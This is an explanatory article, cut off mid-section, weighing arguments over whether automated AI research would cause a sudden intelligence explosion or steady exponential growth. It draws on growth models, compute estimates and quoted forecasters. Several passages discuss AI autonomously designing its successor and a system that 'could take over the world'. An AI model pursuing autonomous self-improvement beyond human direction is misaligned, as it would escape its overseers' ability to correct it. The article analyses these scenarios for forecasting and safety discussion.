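# Automated AI research and the shape of an intelligence explosion: rapid jump or smooth exponential

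## The question and the terms it is argued in

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the research that improves them and years of advances arrive within months or less. Some researchers expect one within a few years, while others expect progress to continue at a steady rate, or to slow, even after machines do all the research.

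The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine (Good, 1962). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. The central passage, quoted at the start of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

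Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes this condition when quoting him.

Good's date was wrong, and he also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which his argument doesn't establish. It gives a reason to think that a better designer can make a still better designer, but it leaves open how long each round takes and how much each round gains. If every round is much harder than the one before, progress could be slow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky therefore treats the question as one of growth rates, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking in becoming a better thinker.

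### Why AI companies now plan for it

For decades nobody could make much progress on that question, because until recently no machine did any AI research worth measuring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported in November that AI agents at Google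 DeepMind already control part of the computing power for developing the next models.

An automated AI researcher, in the strict sense, is an AI system that can do all the work of the best human AI researchers, cheaply enough to run many copies. No company has shown one. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still choose the research directions and judge which results to pursue. The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether recent models could discover, unaided, a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. This result covers one technique in an early version of the test, so it is weak evidence of how long the gap will last, but it does show that writing most of the code is different from doing the research.

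The clause about cost matters because a system could pass any test of ability and still add little to the workforce until its running costs fell. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the first system to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of useful human thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

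Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the feedback in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, but people use the term in two senses, which causes confusion. Ord applies it to everything from a little machine help with mostly human work to full automation, whether the gains explode or die out. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has credited recent gains in the Gemini models to recursive self-improvement while saying that the lab is still far from a complete cycle of it. These statements are consistent only because the first uses the broad sense and the second the narrow one. The broad sense is more useful here because it leaves the size of the effect open. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that existing systems can retain useful changes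 and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but does not find that anyone has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Computing power and software

AI progress comes from more computing power ("compute") and better software. Developers can get more compute by spending more on chips or by waiting for hardware researchers to design better ones. GPT-3, for example, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, and the extra scale took it from incoherent text to coherent dialogue and working code. Software, in this debate, means nearly everything except the chips: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, and the tools and prompts around the finished system.

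Some software improvements let a developer get the same performance from less compute, while others produce abilities that earlier systems lacked. The two overlap, because a developer who can train a model more cheaply usually trains a more capable one for the same money. Efficiency is easier to measure than new abilities. From studies of language models, Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling roughly every six months, a figure between the estimates of about eight months for training and about four for running a model. The estimate is very uncertain, but at that rate a fixed stock of chips would do four times as much after a year.

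This is why software gets most of the attention. Suppose an AI system finds a way to run AI systems on half the computing power. The developer can deploy the improvement almost at once, and the same data centres can then run twice as many automated researchers looking for the next one. If the system instead designs a better chip, manufacturing it and building a data centre around it takes years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software for this reason. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and training methods on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

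Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. It's shorter for software than for chips but still well above zero, because a frontier training run can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much.

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer could have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. With efficiency doubling every six months, that workforce would grow a hundredfold in about 40 months, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by as much.

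Adding researchers may not speed up progress proportionally, because the easiest discoveries are made first, experiments use up compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs take time. Researchers summarise the first of these difficulties with the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, once research is fully automated, progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

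### Three intervals

Forecasters in this field often give a range such as "6 to 36 months". Readers can't interpret the range unless the forecaster says which events begin and end the period, and people confuse at least three different periods.

The first interval runs from today to the first automated AI researcher. The second, the takeoff interval, runs from that system to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third runs from superintelligence to a world in which medicine, industry and daily life look different.

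The dates depend heavily on the starting event. A range of 6 to 36 months from December 2026 ends between June 2027 and December 2029. If OpenAI met its target of March 2028 and counting began then, the same range would end between September 2028 and March 2031. Even that starting point is ambiguous, because OpenAI describes its planned researcher as working under human supervision, and a system could fit that description before it could do all of a top researcher's work.

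The end point shifts just as easily. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) distinguishes the first two intervals. He estimates that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and treats what follows as a separate step. But in the subtitle he predicts superintelligence by 2030, while the milestone in the text is AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than being much better than all of them. Forecasters who use different end points could agree on every model release of the next five years and still report different takeoff intervals.

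The last interval depends on things that have little to do with AI research. Anthropic notes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. The company expects these bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people experience, even if laboratory research moves as fast as its computers allow. A forecast of superintelligence in 2029 therefore does not imply that the economy will be unrecognisable that year. The intervals also overlap, because AI is already changing some kinds of work and partial automation may bring full automation sooner.

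### Speed, growth rate and jumps

People who call a takeoff "fast" or "smooth" may be referring to any of three separate properties of a growth curve. Most combinations of the three are possible.

Speed is the amount of change per calendar month. The growth rate is the proportional change per month, and the question here is whether it stays constant or rises. A jump is a gain from one system to the next that is far larger than expected from the earlier trend.

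The table shows how many months each of four hypothetical curves takes to reach a given level. All four start at 1.

| Curve | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 | Reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 every six months | 6 | 18 | 42 | 90 | 186 |
| Exponential: doubles every six months | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Exponential: doubles every month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Faster than exponential: the first doubling takes six months, each later one three-quarters as long as the last | 6 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 16.4 | 18.3 |

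None of these curves has a jump in it. "Smooth exponential" describes the shape of a curve and doesn't imply that growth is slow. The curve that doubles every month is a smooth exponential, and it reaches 4,096 after a year. The accelerating curve has the "explosive" shape, but each of its first seven doublings takes longer than a month, so it grows more slowly than the exponential for more than a year and a half.

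The factor of three-quarters comes from a toy model in Forethought, where each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, twice the workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time. If it needs exactly twice the work, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If it needs three times the work, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before.

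Progress can also be fast while it is slowing. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes about 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The feedback fades throughout, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in its first year. The accelerating row, taken literally, reaches infinity at month 24, so some limit would stop a real process before then. Ord shows that growth can also outpace every exponential without heading for infinity at any fixed date.

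Two measures of AI ability are often used to estimate these properties from data. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a set success rate, often 50%. Anthropic cites a doubling of this length roughly every four months, compared with every seven in an earlier period, which would mean the growth rate has risen. A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI publishes the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

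Jumps are hard to distinguish from steeper trends. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of a chart published by Anthropic, estimates that the score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, a gain that had previously taken around six months. One model is not enough to tell whether this was a jump, after which the old trend resumes from a higher level, or the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic estimates the speed-up at 1.86 times if the new trend begins at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it begins one model later.

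In one respect, all AI progress comes in steps, because it arrives with individual systems. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where the volume rises in steps too brief for the ear to notice. People do notice the steps when a generation of AI systems takes months. Ordinary steps are not jumps in the sense above, and an explosion can happen without jumps. Forethought's analysis assumes only business-as-usual improvements that feed back into the research.

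The last term, compression, expresses speed as the number of years of progress at the earlier pace that occur in one calendar year. If efficiency went from doubling every six months to doubling every month, a year would contain twelve doublings instead of two, a compression of six.

### Three positions

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview about the company's findings that AI progress would speed up "rather than stay the same, or diminish" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). These three possibilities roughly match the positions in the debate. On the rapid view, which Patel holds and Chan and colleagues consider possible, automated research compresses years of progress into months. On the smooth-exponential view, progress continues at a constant proportional rate even after AI takes over the research, because the extra machine labour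 goes into problems that keep getting harder. On the weak-feedback view, AI does help to improve AI, but the effect stays small or fades. Naam (2026) makes a sceptic's case for this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

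## The case for years of progress within months

The modern argument for a rapid explosion has four premises. AI research is digital work with quick, measurable results, so AI may take it over before most other jobs. The chips used to train a model can then run a huge workforce of its copies. Each improvement the copies find makes that workforce larger, faster or more capable. Many improvements remain to be found, because current software is far from the best that a given stock of chips allows.

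In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these premises in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. He estimated that better algorithms were making AI about ten times more efficient every two years. He argued that automated researchers could do a decade of that work in a year or less, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. A similar scale-up had produced the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and this one would start from systems already as good as expert researchers. He assumed that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, which allows for a lot of wasted effort.

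Later versions of the argument have the same structure. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it into a simple economic model in their 2025 analysis for Forethought. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects one year of automated research to bring as much progress as people made in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

### Research that a computer can do and score

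Aschenbrenner argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to automate only AI research, which people do on computers. AI would not need to automate physical work such as robotics or laboratory biology, where doubts about its effect on the world often start. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, interprets the result and starts again. Several of the field's biggest advances were also simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output.

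Chan and colleagues add that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate this job early, and unmatched data on it, because they do the work themselves. They cite cases in which AI systems outperformed human experts at solving an AI safety problem and at predicting which research ideas would work. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. So AI can already do some parts of the job that seem to need judgement, but it fails at others that sound more routine.

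An automated researcher also has to tell a good result from a bad one. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objects that someone must first define a score that a system can't game, and that this is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good scores exist. The main one is held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text left out of its training. He also suggests scores that would work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system that has seen nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

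His other reply is that methods found on narrow tests tend to work elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to improve machine translation, and it also proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared the datasets and architectures of 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the long first stage of training, than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

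This is good evidence that work on narrow tests can produce general gains, because it has done so repeatedly. It's weaker evidence that machines could run the whole process, because in each case people decided which result was worth trying on other problems. A system without that judgement might raise its score and achieve little else.

### The analogy with mathematics

Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. A year later they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems that perhaps no human had seriously attempted. By October an OpenAI system had solved one of the seven Millennium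 Prize problems in 88 hours. These are famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each.

Patel expects AI research to follow the same path because it also rewards persistence on well-specified problems and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, published in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented the architecture two years earlier. A tireless system that had read everything might have done so.

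The analogy needs some care, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Math 2.0* (2026) that computers can check proofs objectively, the work requires no physical experiments, and there is plenty of high-quality data to learn from. AI research is also done on computers, but its results are harder to check. A failed proof wastes only the computing power used to attempt it, whereas a failed AI experiment also wastes the chip time used to run it.

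A different objection is that AI has learned to prove mathematical statements, but as Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, proof is only one part of mathematics, and someone first has to choose the statement. There are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out if it took them in order. Being able to judge which questions are interesting wouldn't be enough either, because there are too many to look at. Good mathematicians somehow find the important questions without generating most of the others.

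Ord roughly quantifies the value of a good question. If a theorem takes a certain number of bits to write down, the yes-or-no question behind it contains all but one of them, and the answer supplies the last. So asking a good question can be at least half the work. He thinks discovering new fields matters even more. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them.

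There is very little evidence that AI can do either of these things. There is also no good benchmark for asking questions, so there is no obvious way to train a system to do it. Ord says AI may still gain these abilities, possibly very quickly. His essay is about mathematics, but it bears on AI research because he compares choosing a question to choosing a hypothesis in science.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can help them more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want to know which methods make training cheaper or models more capable, and deep learning has needed little new theory so far. Working through thousands of minor questions could therefore be extremely valuable to an AI company, even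 though it would do little for mathematics.

That answers the point about new theory better than the point about choosing questions. People had picked out the Millennium problems as important long before any AI worked on them, and nobody has a comparable list of the experiments that would produce the next transformer. Douglas's example can support either side. If the ingredients were available for two years before anyone combined them, a persistent machine might have combined them sooner, but the delay also suggests that the hard part was knowing what to try. The analogy makes it likely that AI will soon be superhuman at the well-specified parts of AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the job, which full automation also requires.

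### From one model to millions of researchers

The next premise is that if AI can do the whole job, developers could run an enormous number of copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies.

The following round numbers, which don't describe any real model, illustrate how many copies of a model its training chips could run. Suppose training takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Suppose also that the finished model uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word, and that each copy produces 100 tokens a second. Each copy then needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the chips can run about 5.8 million copies at once.

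The number of copies depends heavily on the model's size. If the model needed ten times as many operations per token, there would be enough compute for 580,000 copies. Forethought estimated that the chips used to train the frontier models of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of them at about ten words a second, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

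The calculation depends most on how many researchers each copy is equivalent to. The table applies four assumptions about this to the same illustrative chips.

| Assumption | Equivalent number of human researchers |
|---|---|
| One copy does the work of one researcher | 5.8 million |
| A human thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as in Situational Awareness | About 350 million |
| A researcher's working day takes 500,000 tokens, as in Chan and colleagues | About 100 million |
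| A copy needs 3,000 seconds to match one second of expert thought, within the range that Forethought considers possible at first | About 1,900 |

The highest figure is almost 200,000 times the lowest. At the low end, the automated workforce would be no larger than a leading company's current human workforce, and automation would change little at first.

Chan and colleagues' own estimate starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. They divide this by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives about 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of ten times in either direction (2 million to 200 million). But *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that the models in the original study beat human experts over two hours and fell behind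 them over eight. The divisor therefore measures how much a model wrote in a day-long attempt, which may be very different from how much it would have to write to match an expert. Chan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as present ones. If the first such systems need a thousand times more, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 20,000.

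Forethought expects the cost to fall soon after full automation. The speed of an explosion depends heavily on how soon. If efficiency kept doubling every six months, a thousandfold reduction would take five years. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than that, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, the same reduction would take between one year and a little over three. Automated researchers could shorten that time, but only to the extent that they were already affordable.

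The estimate omits other factors that reduce the effective number of copies. A developer needs some of the chips to run experiments and train the next model. Millions of copies of one model may have similar ideas and repeat each other's work, and they can't divide up a problem whose steps must be done in order.

### Improvements that feed back

A large AI workforce would give research a one-time speedup. A feedback loop arises when the workforce's discoveries are used to improve the workforce itself, most simply by letting the same chips run more copies of the AI.

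Developers can also make the copies faster. Aschenbrenner estimated that a company could run a million copies at about 100 times human speed instead of a much larger number at 5 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a year of work takes less than four days, which helps with problems that can't be divided among many workers. Situational Awareness cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as a sign of how quickly speed improves. A year after the original GPT-4 was released, Flash ran about ten times faster than it did, with similar scores on reasoning tests. Copying would also reduce training, because a company could teach one automated researcher and then copy it, whereas it has to teach each new employee separately.

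Improvements in ability may matter most, and they are the hardest to quantify. Chan and colleagues assume in their model that gains in capability increase the effective number of researchers proportionally, which they call potentially questionable. They point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, a more capable model could be worth far more than the headcount implies, and the first few million copies would be worth less unless they are as good as the best humans.

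To show why extra researchers should matter, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is persuasive up to a point, but adding researchers may not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it. A laboratory that lost most of its staff would leave its chips idle, but if it gained staff, they might all end up waiting for the same chips.

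Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on the returns to research effort, r, for which Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on r being above 1. He argues that going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of hundreds of millions is a large enough boost that progress could surge for some time even as the feedback faded. He compares this with a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of national income, which would grow much faster for decades before returning to its normal growth rate.

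Forethought's rough guess is that the initial workforce alone might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two. That would make software progress three to six times as fast, before any further acceleration.

### Room for improvement

None of this matters much if software is already close to its limits. Some limit must exist, because improving training efficiency by a factor of 10²⁵ would, as Aschenbrenner notes, mean training a model like GPT-4 with fewer than about ten arithmetic operations. A factor of 100,000 seems much more achievable to him, because he thinks the previous decade of research delivered about that much and current methods are still wasteful. Llama 3, for example, uses as much computation to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a difficult question.

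The human brain also suggests that AI has much room to improve. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that language models need. Forethought expects that training the first automated researchers will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. Human intelligence is also unlikely to be the upper limit, since humans are just the first species on Earth able to do science.

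The brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but not how to achieve it on existing chips or how long the search would take. Forethought cites a study of several decades of progress in algorithms generally, in which nearly half of the classes of algorithm hardly improved on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models have so far been among the fast improvers, but computing power was growing quickly at the same time, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth.

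Eth and Davidson argue that because there are limits to improvement, the earlier AI research is automated, the more improvements will remain for the automated researchers to find. They conclude that people who expect automation soon should also think an intelligence explosion more likely.

### Which premises opponents deny

People who expect a smooth exponential can accept that enormous numbers of AIs will do all the research. They deny that the resulting improvements will strengthen this AI workforce faster than the remaining problems get harder. Aschenbrenner thought it would be a strange coincidence if the two effects balanced exactly.

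Many who expect weak feedback argue that a larger workforce would not achieve much because experiments need chips. Aschenbrenner credits the most compelling form of this objection to his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury's argument is that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them have worked on the wrong problems and without AI companies' accumulated knowledge.

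In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of the premise about automation. He agrees that AI will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips, and he expects this to make experiments much easier. But he does not expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature", so he denies that the resulting improvements would make the workforce far more capable.

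Others mainly disagree about when AI will be able to do the whole job. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Neither considered the gap between their probabilities very large.

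## The case for a smooth exponential

The smooth-exponential view combines two claims. The first is that there will be no jump, because automation arrives gradually. The second is that the growth rate won't rise, because the extra research labour will only be enough to maintain it. The arguments for the first claim are much better, and the best-known people associated with the view have mostly defended only that one.

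### What its best-known supporters wrote

The most quoted version of this argument is in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He ends with the hope that humanity will "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

Altman's remark about looking ahead and behind describes a real property of exponentials. If something doubles every year, the coming year will add as much as has accumulated so far, so growth looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on the curve. Altman adds that people adjust quickly. They were amazed that a model could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they were asking when it would write a beautiful novel.

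This argument is about how progress feels, and it would apply to many curves, including ones that speed up. Altman expects technological progress to "keep accelerating", and he writes that if AI can do a decade of research in a year or a month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". He calls the use of existing AI tools to build better ones a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes a loop in which AI's revenue pays for more data centres, and a possible later one in which robots build more robots and chip factories.

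Supporters also appeal to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that technology's growth rate rises because each generation of tools helps to build the next. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029, followed by acceleration until humans and computers essentially merge around 2045. That process would be gradual, but its growth rate would not be constant.

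Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to the strict view, at least about the past. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that public opinion swings between despair and excitement every few months, but that behind these swings there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". A month later, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected three years earlier, give or take a year or two. The title refers to how close he thinks the end is. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction, he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

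Amodei did not claim, however, that the straight line would continue as research is automated. In the January essay he wrote that the feedback loop was gathering steam every month, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. According to a summary of the interview published under the same title, he rejected both the view that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies and the view that recursive self-improvement will happen overnight. His evidence for something in between was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to about $10 billion in three years. Revenue growth shows how fast customers adopt AI, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI could improve itself.

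### Automation in instalments

The argument against a jump goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely valuable, so its developer would put it to work. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. Competition makes long gaps unlikely, because if a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

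Christiano later illustrated this by adding AI's research contribution to people's. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research, while AI contributes 1 unit at first and doubles its contribution every six months. At six-month intervals, the total is 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164 and 228. Its growth rises from 1% in the first six months to 39% in the last six, and AI overtakes people in the fourth year without any jump.

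Christiano also defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year and a one-year doubling requires 100%, so even a "slow" takeoff involves a very large acceleration. AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions to the same pattern, in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only exceptions it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was not an exception. This is good evidence about whole economies, but weaker evidence about research inside one company, which can change its methods much faster than an economy can.

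The word "slow" caused a lot of confusion. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

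Yudkowsky's main objection is that gradual changes in a technology can have sudden effects. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting either species for its ability to build technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if a feature makes AI far more useful, they will try to include it as early as they can, even in a crude form.

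Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small difference in how many new neutrons each neutron produces determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. After 10,000 generations, a pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average has less than a ten-thousandth of its original neutrons, while a pile with an average of 1.001 has about 22,000 times as many as it started with.

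He is right that a small improvement can turn a fading loop into an explosive one. But the sudden outcome in this example also depends on neutrons going through thousands of generations in a very short time. A generation of AI systems takes months if it needs a new frontier training run. Suppose one loop shrinks by 10% per generation and another grows by 10%. After ten generations of three months each, or two and a half years, they are at 0.35 and 2.6 times their starting levels. Crossing the threshold would therefore change the trend before it produced anything like an explosion, unless AI also made the generations much shorter.

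### How partial automation speeds up research

A simple formula shows what the instalments could look like. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in a research project and is k times as fast as people at that share, while people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − s) + s/k years. The speed-up is therefore:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

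| Share of work automated (s) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI almost instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit in the formula |

At first the AI's speed hardly matters, because the people doing the remaining work determine the pace. When AI does half the work, increasing its speed from 10 times human speed to almost instantaneous raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 times to 2. When it does 99% of the work, the same change raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to 100.

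Now suppose AI does its part of the research almost instantly, and the share of research it can do rises by one percentage point a month, starting from zero. Research is twice as fast after 50 months, ten times as fast after 90, and 100 times as fast after 99. A gradual rise in the automated share rules out a jump, because the speed passes through every value on the way. But the growth rate rises throughout instead of staying constant, and most of the rise comes at the end.

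Automation is gradual in the relevant sense only if each step is small compared with the work that people still do. A new model that raised the automated share from 40% to 49% would make research about 18% faster, while one that raised it from 90% to 99% would make research ten times faster. A test that counted automated tasks would show the same nine-point gain in both cases. The argument that automation in instalments leads to smooth growth is therefore more convincing for the early stages than for the last few per cent.

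The formula also assumes that research is a fixed list of tasks and that experiments never wait for chips. It gives how fast researchers work, which may rise much more than how fast AI improves if the remaining discoveries are getting harder.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement won't begin at a precise moment. He still expects a recognisable point after which people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner. This expectation is consistent with Christiano's argument.

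### Help that the trend already includes

The next argument is that AI has been helping AI researchers for years, so any trend measured over those years already includes the benefit. Ord's examples include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. More recently, AI has written code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a bonus for AI assistance counts some of that assistance twice.

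This is a fair warning, but it applies only to about as much help as researchers had while the trend was being set. If AI does 10% of the work, the formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.11 times, which would shorten a doubling time of six months to 5.4 months. Nobody could reliably detect that change in noisy data. We should therefore expect the past curve to look smooth if only a small amount of the work was automated, whatever larger amounts would do.

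The estimated speedups have been growing. In the February interview, Amodei estimated that AI was making Anthropic about 15–20% more productive, compared with about 5% six months earlier. If AI did its share instantly, it was doing 13–17% of the work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If he is right, part of it comes from higher spending, which has driven the trend all along.

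### AI in place of more staff and money

The best argument for a constant growth rate starts from how much it has cost to keep the rate constant so far. The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones. In Ord's notation, if A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, the proportional growth rate of technology is:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

Here δ measures the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers, L, stays fixed, the level of technology, A, keeps rising, but its growth rate falls, so progress is slower than exponential. To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β.

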